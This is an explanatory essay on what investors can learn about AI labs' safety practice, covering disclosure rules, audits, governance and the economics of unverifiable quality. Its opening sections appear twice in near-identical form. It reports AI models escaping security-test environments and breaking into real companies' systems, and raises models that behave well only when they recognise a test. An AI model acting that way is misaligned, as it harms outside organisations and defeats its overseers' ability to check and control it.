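# What investors can know about safety practice at AI labs

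## What investors want to know about an AI lab's safety practice

In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, told Google in late July. Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could first read about it on 18 September, when Google confirmed the break-ins after a newspaper asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

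Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Every company has some, because managers see more than the people who fund them. It matters more with AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, partly because they depend on outside money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $107.3 billion from share sales in November 2026, by The Tech Portal's count. Much of the evidence on whether labs are careful also concerns unreleased models, which outsiders cannot try.

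Safety practice is what a lab does to test its models, limit their dangers, handle incidents and settle internal objections. Many labs describe part of it in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

AI labs have two kinds of investor. A financial investor, such as a venture, pension or sovereign fund, wants a return on its shares. A strategic investor is also the lab's supplier, customer or competitor. Google, for example, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, supplies it with computing capacity and sells a rival model. Anthropic has a separate class of non-voting shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration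 Statement* (2026). A company files this document with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before selling shares to the public.

Either sort of investor might ask to see a lab's test results, the decisions it based on them, its record of incidents, and its internal disputes. Different people inside the lab hold this information in different forms.

### Test results and the decisions taken on them

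Before a lab releases a model, its evaluation staff, often with outside contractors, test the model for dangerous capabilities. A common computer security test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. The tests produce many transcripts and a success rate, which staff condense into a report for the people who decide whether to release the model.

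Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These people receive the test results in Capabilities Reports, on what the model can do, and Safeguards Reports, on how well the protections work. OpenAI plans to publish both with each new launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That would not cover a model that OpenAI tests and then holds back. Investors also would not learn from these reports what the Safety Advisory Group advised or whether leadership overruled it, and I suspect many would value that information more than the reports themselves.

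## What investors want to know about an AI lab's safety practice

In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, told Google in late July. Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could not read about the break-ins until 18 September, when Google confirmed them after a newspaper asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

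Economists call such a gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Every company has some, because managers see more than the people who fund them. It matters more with AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They depend on outside money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $107.3 billion from share sales in November 2026, by The Tech Portal's count. Much of the evidence on whether the labs are careful also concerns unreleased models, which outsiders cannot try.

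Safety practice is what a lab does to test its models, limit their dangers, handle incidents and settle internal objections. Many labs describe part of it in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

AI labs have two kinds of investor. A financial investor, such as a venture, pension or sovereign wealth fund, wants a return on its shares. A strategic investor is also the lab's supplier, customer or competitor. Google, for example, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, supplies it with computing capacity and sells a rival model. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*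 (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before selling shares to the public.

Either kind of investor might ask to see a lab's test results and the decisions it made in response, its incidents, and its internal disputes. Different people inside the lab hold each kind of information, and in different forms.

### Test results and the decisions taken on them

Before a release, a lab's evaluation staff, often with outside contractors, test the model for dangerous abilities. A common test in computer security is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. The tests produce many transcripts and a success rate, which staff condense into a report for the people who decide whether to release the model.

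At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Test results enter this process through Capabilities Reports, which cover what the model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which cover how well the protections work. OpenAI plans to publish both with each new launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That plan does not cover models that OpenAI tests but does not release. The reports are also not a record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether leadership overruled it. Knowing whether leadership overruled the group might be more useful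 to an investor than everything else in a report.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover what its models can do, how it guards against the dangers, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company redacts some details, such as training methods and partner organisations, and members of the public who buy its shares get only the redacted version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its board, has more access. Since April 2026 the trustees have had a right to regular briefings, can request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy.

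Even an investor who obtained a model's evaluation score could be misled by it, because the score depends on how thoroughly testers try to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or letting the model reason step by step before answering. Its staff had recorded the weakness in an internal report, and the company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. By February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its danger thresholds, for models that automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When assessments are that subjective, the useful evidence is the debate among the assessors, and less of it is written down.

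Published frameworks also leave open what a lab will do after a bad result. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the 2026 version, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone, because if a careful lab paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI likewise reserves the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, provided overall risk does not rise. An investor trying to predict what either lab will do therefore has to guess how its managers will judge their competitors.

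Labs can disclose any of this information soon after they learn it. On 7 August 2026, at a time of its own choosing, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from internal tests.

### Incidents

An incident is an event in which a model, or the people and systems around it, caused harm or escaped the limits the lab had set. Evaluation and security staff and their contractors hold the evidence, sometimes unread, in transcripts of what the model wrote and did and in logs of network traffic.

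In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April. The search began on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. By Anthropic's account, neither it nor Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had known that the test machines could reach the internet. If an investor had asked in June whether Claude had attacked anyone, Anthropic would have said no in good faith, because it didn't yet know about the April case.

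A lab may report few incidents because it is careful or because it doesn't look for them. To interpret the number, an investor would need to know how much of its own record the lab reads.

Once staff have read the transcripts, the lab decides how to describe the event. Google said the Gemini break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google likened the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security holes. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, replied that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks. Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the model's values. That may well be right,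 but readers can't check it without the transcripts. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript, lightly redacted, and withheld the rest for the time being to protect the organisations concerned.

Several parties that held no Alphabet shares knew about the Gemini break-ins. Irregular knew, and Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Knowledge of what happened was also fragmented. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, according to a person familiar with the tests, the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A lab may have to ask its contractor what happened before it can tell anyone else.

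### Internal disputes

Staff who build and test models sometimes think that a test was too weak or a release too early. They raise these objections in forum posts, messages to managers and formal complaints, which go mostly to the people they are about. Anthropic lists three main channels for its employees, including an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. In February 2026 it expanded the channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and added a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Outsiders can read the procedure, but they cannot see how often employees use it or what managers do with the complaints.

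Shareholders mostly learn of a dispute inside a lab when somebody leaves and talks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving, according to The State of AI, a small commentary site. An investor can learn from one resignation that one person objected, but not how many colleagues agreed and stayed. Letters from outsiders are even weaker evidence of internal disagreement. About 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless on the eve of its listing, The National reported, but the best-known signatories work elsewhere and could not see the arguments inside the company.

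### Why a shareholder would care, and who else is hurt

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a model running out of control is an operational risk that grows as models act more autonomously on real systems. For investors, he said, it can lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or lost trust among business customers. He wanted Anthropic to disclose its material safety incidents, meaning those important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh them in an investment decision. He also wanted to know whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models.

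Lost trust and halted releases would quickly hurt Anthropic's finances. Its customers pay largely by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company owes $69.8 billion on purchases and leases within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and fast-growing sales, so one delayed model would not ruin it. But a lab that has promised to hold back dangerous models can lose income because of a single test result while still owing its suppliers.

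The most obvious risk is lawsuits, which Anthropic told investors it could face over harm its models cause. It also warned that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, including another company's, could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders in even the most careful lab could therefore lose money because of the least careful one, and their shares give them no right to see that lab's records.

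Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, but other people can lose more. In the worst of Anthropic's three cases, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. The victims' owners may hold no Anthropic shares. Anthropic's filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School described these as a governance issue with possible consequences for society. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, but its prospectus is written for buyers of stock. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words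 on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus on the risks to everybody else. Investors can do a limited amount for the public, because a danger to other people may never become material to investors if it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a new law.

### Who owns the labs in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Buyers got very little control, because the seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A public shareholder who learned something alarming could sell, or perhaps sue, but could not replace the management. Many earlier investors cannot readily sell, because lock-up agreements bind most of them for up to 180 days and the largest for up to a year.

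xAI, Elon Musk's lab, belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted, and SpaceX listed in June. OpenAI is still private. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Google DeepMind sits inside Alphabet and Meta's lab inside Meta Platforms, both of which went public long before the present boom.

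A private company owes its investors the information that their contracts and company law require, and it can tell one investor more than another. A listed company must publish a prospectus and then regular reports to everyone at once, and it is legally liable for material misstatements. Anthropic moved from the first set of rules to the second during 2026. On 1 June it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC and announced that it had done so (Anthropic, 2026), but the public could not read the company's account of its risks until 26 October. The rules allow this if the company publishes the filing and its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

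Investors learn less about a lab from a stock market listing when the lab is one part of a larger business. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors, while SpaceX's has 38, which also cover rockets and satellites. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so an incident that would seriously affect a stand-alone lab may be too small to count as material for either.

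## Four views on whether investors can know enough

An investor who wants to know more than a lab publishes can ask, and can refuse to invest without an answer. Some people think that is enough. Others want the law to make labs disclose more, or want independent graders and auditors to do the checking. Still others doubt that investors would do much with the information if they had it.

### Bargaining is enough

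Labs and market analysts assume this view more often than they argue for it. Anthropic made part of the case in a draft of its prospectus, which Wang and Soni reviewed for Reuters in September 2026. The company wrote that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was "a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it". If so, a careful lab gains by showing investors its safety practice, and investors can treat a refusal to do so as a warning. In TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also argued that the way Anthropic competes could start a "race to the top" on safety, in which rivals would copy a careful lab rather than look worse than it.

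The largest investors have some power to demand information about safety. In May 2026 GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, co-led a round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. An investor of that size can hire specialists to read a lab's test reports and make its investment conditional on seeing them. It can also negotiate information rights, which entitle it to receive or inspect the company's information.

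Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors' influence goes beyond their votes, because whoever controls the capital, computing power or knowledge a start-up needs has influence over it that its formal rules do not show. Weiss warns that profit-seeking investors can use this influence to wear down directors appointed to protect the public. An investor who wanted to see safety results could also use it to press for them.

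Investors can also pay less for a company's shares when they lack information about it. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after publication. PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would keep control or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. It separately warned that a risk premium would stay in the offer price unless the prospectus gave a credible strategy for using several suppliers after 2029. A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for bearing a risk, and it lowers the price at which the company can sell its shares. On this reasoning, a lab that discloses nothing about its safety tests will get less for its shares, so a lab with good results gains by disclosing them.

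Some analysts welcomed Anthropic's long list of dangers for similar reasons. James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers told The Straits Times that such disclosures did more good than harm in the long run because they showed management understood the risks. Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research said the disclosures helped investors assess risks that are hard to quantify.

Anthropic gave investors a reason to doubt that the market rewards safety. In the same draft, Wang and Soni reported, it called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, and did not disclose what it spends. Earlier that month, it had reported that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. An investor who wanted to reward a lab for spending more on safety would need figures covering a longer period, and comparable figures from the lab's rivals.

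Small shareholders also have no one to bargain with, so somebody with fifty shares cannot ask to read a test transcript. Even a large fund that threatens to walk away has little influence if another fund is waiting to take its place.

### The law must require disclosure

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that investors lack "decision-useful information" about AI. Its authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. When they wrote, in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and had no duty to report regularly to the public. Listed companies had that duty but no guidance on what to report about AI, and the project judged their disclosures to be platitudes.

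Their best argument against relying on the market is that a share price reflects only the information that buyers and sellers already have, so it cannot show that a company is withholding something. Someone who trusts bargaining could reply that investors will mark down any company that is vague. That may be true, but if careful and careless labs are equally vague, investors will mark both down, which gives neither a reason to be more careful.

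Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC apply its existing materiality standard. To decide whether a possible event is material, US courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be severe enough, and many of the dangers that AI labs warn about are unlikely but severe.

Strauss and colleagues expect that once companies must publish, auditors, insurers and researchers will build on what they publish, and investors will offer well-run companies cheaper capital and charge badly run ones more. They therefore regard a rule written for investors as a form of public oversight. Citing the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents as a precedent, they want a similar rule for AI and an end to the exemptions that let very large companies stay private. Anthropic's listing has since brought it into the SEC's reporting system, but OpenAI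 remains outside.

Their standard would still miss some of what a safety-minded investor wants to know. They would require a report when AI has a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results, and they deliberately avoid thresholds based on what a model can do. A lab could discover in testing that a model had dangerous abilities, keep the model in-house, and have no incident to report. The Gemini break-ins, which by Google's account did no damage, might not have required a report either.

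People also disagree about whom disclosure should serve. Strauss and colleagues hope informed investors will push companies to reduce risks, which would also protect other people. Chakravorti, who wants a second prospectus for the public, is less confident that investor pressure would protect everyone. If he is right, a company could comply with every rule written for shareholders and still leave out the dangers that matter most to everyone else.

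### Outside graders and auditors can check for investors

A disclosure rule gives every investor the same document, but most investors cannot judge it. Few funds have the expertise to tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was thorough, and it would be wasteful for each fund to acquire it. Advocates of independent assessment want a specialist body to do the work once and publish a result that everyone can use.

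Two non-profit organisations already publish scorecards that grade or rank labs' safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the leading labs for its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, based in France, rates how well labs manage risk. Both rely heavily on what labs make public. Scorecards can help an investor compare labs, because each lab describes its safety work in its own terms and chooses what to emphasise, whereas a grader asks all of them the same questions. A poor grade can also give a lab a reason to publish more, if it thinks the grader marked it down for missing evidence.

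Other advocates think public evidence will never be enough, and that someone outside the lab has to see the private evidence. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote audits of the most advanced AI developers. In an audit, an independent body uses non-public material to check a lab's safety claims. The usual comparison is with accountants, who see a company's books and publish an opinion on its accounts without publishing the books. Audits could therefore cover safety evidence that is too sensitive to publish, which disclosure rules cannot do. For example, an auditor could read the transcript of an attack and tell investors whether the lab had described it fairly.

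Audits and mandatory disclosure are compatible. Strauss and colleagues want disclosure partly so that a market for audits can develop. An advocate of audits could add that a mandatory statement is of little use until somebody has checked it.

Some people who are pessimistic about corporate governance also support outside referees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, considers paying lab employees according to safety results. It warns that safety may be hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have outsized influence over pay, and a board that had already begun to put profit first could manipulate the numbers. The chapter therefore prefers an external referee, along the lines of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same worry applies when investors rely on a score that a lab has given itself.

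Weiss points out that independent directors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a lab's founders but also know less, and so may be worse at spotting problems. Auditors also start out knowing less than the founders. Access to the lab would reduce this disadvantage, but unless the law requires audits, the lab decides how much access to give.

Anthropic has promised some access. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab, without waiting for its rivals. He thinks it will take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators help shareholders only if they are free to publish their findings, including those that embarrass the lab.

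### Information is not the main obstacle

All of these proposals assume that better-informed investors would make labs safer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives reasons to doubt it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments over time.

Suppose a company pollutes less than it could, and its shareholders approve. A bidder then offers them a high price for their shares, planning to raise profits by polluting more. Small shareholders sell even if they know exactly what the bidder intends, because each knows that one sale will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds and so feels little responsibility for the outcome. Managers who want to stay in charge foresee this and start polluting before any bidder appears.

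OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power over their boards, but the Review argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers also hold shares in the labs and, unlike ordinary shareholders, can bring the company to a halt. The Review calls them "superstakeholders". Employees and suppliers paid in cash usually want a stable company that will keep paying them, but those paid in shares can gain a great deal if a risky strategy succeeds. Employee share sales valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024.

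The Review's main example is OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The non-profit board that fired him had no shareholders and no duty to raise profits. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, assured them of jobs and was central to negotiating Altman's return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The Review admits that it can only speculate about what happened, but the board had the formal authority to act on whatever it knew about Altman and still could not keep him out.

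Anthropic now has more shareholders of this kind. When it listed, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50* (2026). All six make chips or sell computing capacity, so they profit when AI labs build more.

Financial investors have their own reasons to favour speed. Venture capital funds expect one or two successful investments to cover the losses on many failures, and the Review notes that this gives them an incentive to encourage high-risk strategies. Such a fund might read an alarming test report carefully and still want the lab to release the model.

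Investors who wanted more caution would have little power to get it at Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that ordinary shareholders must have faith that the seven founders will do the right thing. Anthropic's prospectus presents the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a safeguard, but Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

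The public also cannot count on shareholders to hold the trustees to their task. Before the listing, the Review reported that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could sue to enforce the trust's terms. The Review wrote that they might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who let it make money unsafely.

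On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he keeps his word, investors who press for faster releases will fail, and those who press for slower ones may fail too.

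Some investors may prefer not to know, though the Review does not make this claim. US insider-trading rules can stop a shareholder who receives important confidential information about a listed company from trading until the information becomes public, so a fund that wants to stay free to sell has a reason not to ask.

The pessimists have not shown that information is useless. Weiss argues that managers may act unsafely because they put other goals ahead of safety or because they fail to notice a danger. Better information among investors would do little about the first cause, but it could help with the second, because more people would be looking for dangers. Weiss also doubts that limiting profits makes investors more careful. An investor with a capped return has less to gain from the company's future, and so less reason to accept lower value today for stricter safety standards that pay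 off later. By that logic, a long-term investor with no cap might sometimes push for caution.

The remedies the Review considers also depend on information. One is to give employees more shares after three years if the lab has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. Another is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. A third is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. Somebody would have to decide whether the lab had met the goals or kept to the mission, and investors would have to trust the answer. Another obstacle, according to the Review, is that few investors want to buy such bonds. The Review concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to "private ordering", the arrangements companies and investors make among themselves.

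### Where the views part

Five questions divide these views.

- What do investors see now? If the largest investors already read a lab's test results before they pay, the case for new rules rests mainly on everybody else. If even they do not, bargaining has failed where it had the best chance of working.
- Do investors learn in time? A report that arrives after an investor has bought the shares, or after the lab has released the model, can explain a loss but not prevent it. A legal deadline helps only if the lab has noticed the problem.
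- Can anyone check safety at all? Disclosure rules, scorecards and audits all need something reliable to report. If a model can recognise a test and behave well for its duration, an auditor with full access may learn little more than the lab knows.
- What must stay secret? Some evidence could help attackers or competitors. The case for audits depends on whether an outsider can see that evidence and still give investors a conclusion specific enough to act on.
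- Would money follow? Investors may be willing to pay more for a careful lab but unable to identify one, in which case better information could change how labs behave. If they would pay the same price either way, it would change very little.

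## The economics of a quality that buyers cannot check

An investor who would pay more for a careful lab has to pay every lab the same if they cannot tell which ones are careful. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970. An invented example helps show what their theories imply for AI labs.

Suppose a lab's founders want to sell it to investors. If the founders have taken care, by testing their models thoroughly, fixing the problems they find and delaying releases when necessary, the lab is worth 100 to its shareholders. If they haven't, it is worth 60, because accidents, lawsuits and lost customers will reduce its profits. Taking care costs the founders 15.

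Suppose that taking care costs founders 15 and raises what informed investors would pay for the company from 60 to 100. If investors can see whether the founders took care, careful founders keep 85 and careless founders get 60. If investors cannot see it, they pay the same price either way, so careful founders end up 15 worse off than careless ones. Investors who realize this will expect no care and pay 60. The founders then get 25 less than they could have, and nobody else gains that 25.

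### Lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, argued that a car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one because its owner soon finds out whether it is a lemon (a bad car) and a buyer cannot. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at one price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, the price falls with it, and more owners decide not to sell.

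The process can destroy the whole market. In Akerlof's numerical example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only ¾*p* to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

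A used car's quality is fixed by the time its owner sells it, but founders can choose how careful their lab is. Careless labs can therefore drive out careful ones in two ways. Careful founders may stop taking care. Those who have already spent money on safety may instead refuse to sell shares at an average price, as the owner of a good car does, and then grow more slowly than careless rivals who accept that price.

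Akerlof argues that the second outcome occurs because the returns to quality go mainly to sellers as a group, not to the seller who provides it. Suppose ten labs are for sale, and investors know how many are careful but not which. One more careful lab raises the average value by 4, so investors pay 4 more for each of the ten. That lab's founders spent 15 on care and got 4 back, while the other nine labs collected 36 between them. This weakens the hope that one careful lab will start a "race to the top", because its rivals have a reason to copy it only if investors can tell the labs apart.

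Akerlof also described lending in such a market. In India, large city banks charged their best customers 6 to 10 per cent interest, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent. A middleman who borrowed in the city and undercut the moneylender would tend to lose money, because he didn't know the villagers and would attract the worst borrowers. An outside fund considering an investment in a lab has a similar reason to ask whether better-informed investors have already turned the deal down.

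### A quality you cannot judge even afterwards

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. They were adding to an earlier classification of search goods and experience goods. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, clothes are a search good because buyers can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good because buyers learn about it by drinking it. A car repair is a typical credence good, because the owner drives away in a working car without knowing whether it needed the new part.

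Investors cannot check much of what they would like to know about a lab's safety. Shareholders cannot tell whether a lab that has had no disaster was careful or lucky, and they may not be able to tell whether a lab that has had one was careless or unlucky. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) makes the same point about hospital patients, who may be unable to tell whether the staff caused a bad outcome.

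Some parts of safety practice are easier to judge. Anyone can check whether a lab published a report when it promised to, and an outsider with access to the logs could check whether a model broke into somebody's computer. But whether a lab's safeguards would hold against a model much more capable than today's is a credence quality. Unlike a mechanic, who usually knows whether a car needed a part, the lab's own staff may not know the answer either.

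The remedies Akerlof listed for the lemons problem, which are guarantees, brand names and licences, also work less well for credence goods. A brand name works because disappointed customers stop buying, but buyers of a credence good may never learn that its quality was poor. Dranove and Jin observe that warranties are uncommon for professional services, and almost unheard of for hospital care, for much the same reason. They note that licensing checks inputs such as training or staffing instead of results. An investor can do something similar by asking how many people and how much computing power a lab devotes to safety, though a lab can spend a lot on safety and still do it badly.

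### Why silence should count against a seller

A good seller can respond to the lemons problem by proving that the product is good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this can also expose bad sellers.

His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and return the box. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since with even three apples in it he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. Since buyers will assume the worst, he does best by giving the true number. The argument works even with only one seller, so investors could apply it to a single lab without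 a rival to compare it with.

In the lab example, founders who can prove at no cost that they took care will do so and get 100. Investors conclude that silent founders were careless and pay them 60. Taking care is profitable again without a law requiring disclosure, although a law against lying must back up what founders say. This result is the best theoretical support for the view that bargaining is enough, and for treating a lab's refusal to show its test results as a warning.

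In his lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) describes this "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. When sellers can credibly disclose quality, good products lower the price of bad ones, rather than the reverse, as happens when they cannot. In his example, paintings are worth between $0 and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, and appraisals are free. If only owners of paintings worth $75,000 or more get an appraisal, buyers will pay $56,250 for an unappraised painting. Owners of paintings worth more than that then want appraisals too, which lowers the price of the rest to about $42,000. This continues until only the owner of a worthless painting has nothing to gain from an appraisal.

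Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything hidden is as bad as it could be, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the decision. Milgrom noted that this requires the buyer to be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

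He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman then reports his best ones, and the buyer should assume that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. So if a lab runs twenty safety tests and puts five in a summary for investors, they should assume that none of the other fifteen results is better than the weakest of the five, though few investors know how many tests the lab ran.

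### When silence proves little

Dranove and Jin report that sellers often do not disclose everything. Theory offers several reasons, and three apply to AI labs.

Disclosure can be expensive. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, managers disclose only news above a certain threshold, which rises with the cost. Suppose that labs are worth anything from 60 to 100 depending on how careful they are, with every value equally likely, and that proving a lab's value costs 5. If all the labs worth less than 70 stay silent, investors will pay 65 for a silent lab, the average value of that group. A lab worth exactly 70 would also have 65 left after paying for proof, so it gains nothing by disclosing, and only labs worth more than 70 disclose. If proof costs 10, the threshold is 80. If it costs 20, no lab discloses,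 and all labs sell at the same price.

The main drawback for AI labs of publishing safety evidence is what other people could do with it, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help attackers or competitors. Investors therefore cannot tell whether a silent lab is hiding a bad result or protecting a secret. Anthropic, for instance, withheld most of the transcripts of its models' break-ins to protect the organisations concerned, a reason that a careful or a careless lab could give. Richarson, citing Verrecchia's later work, adds that the threshold for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. Labs are therefore under less pressure to publish safety assessments that depend heavily on judgment.

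A claim about quality may be impossible for anyone to verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which can be checked, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "We take safety seriously" is also too vague to check. Saying it takes no effort, so careless founders will say it too, and investors should ignore it.

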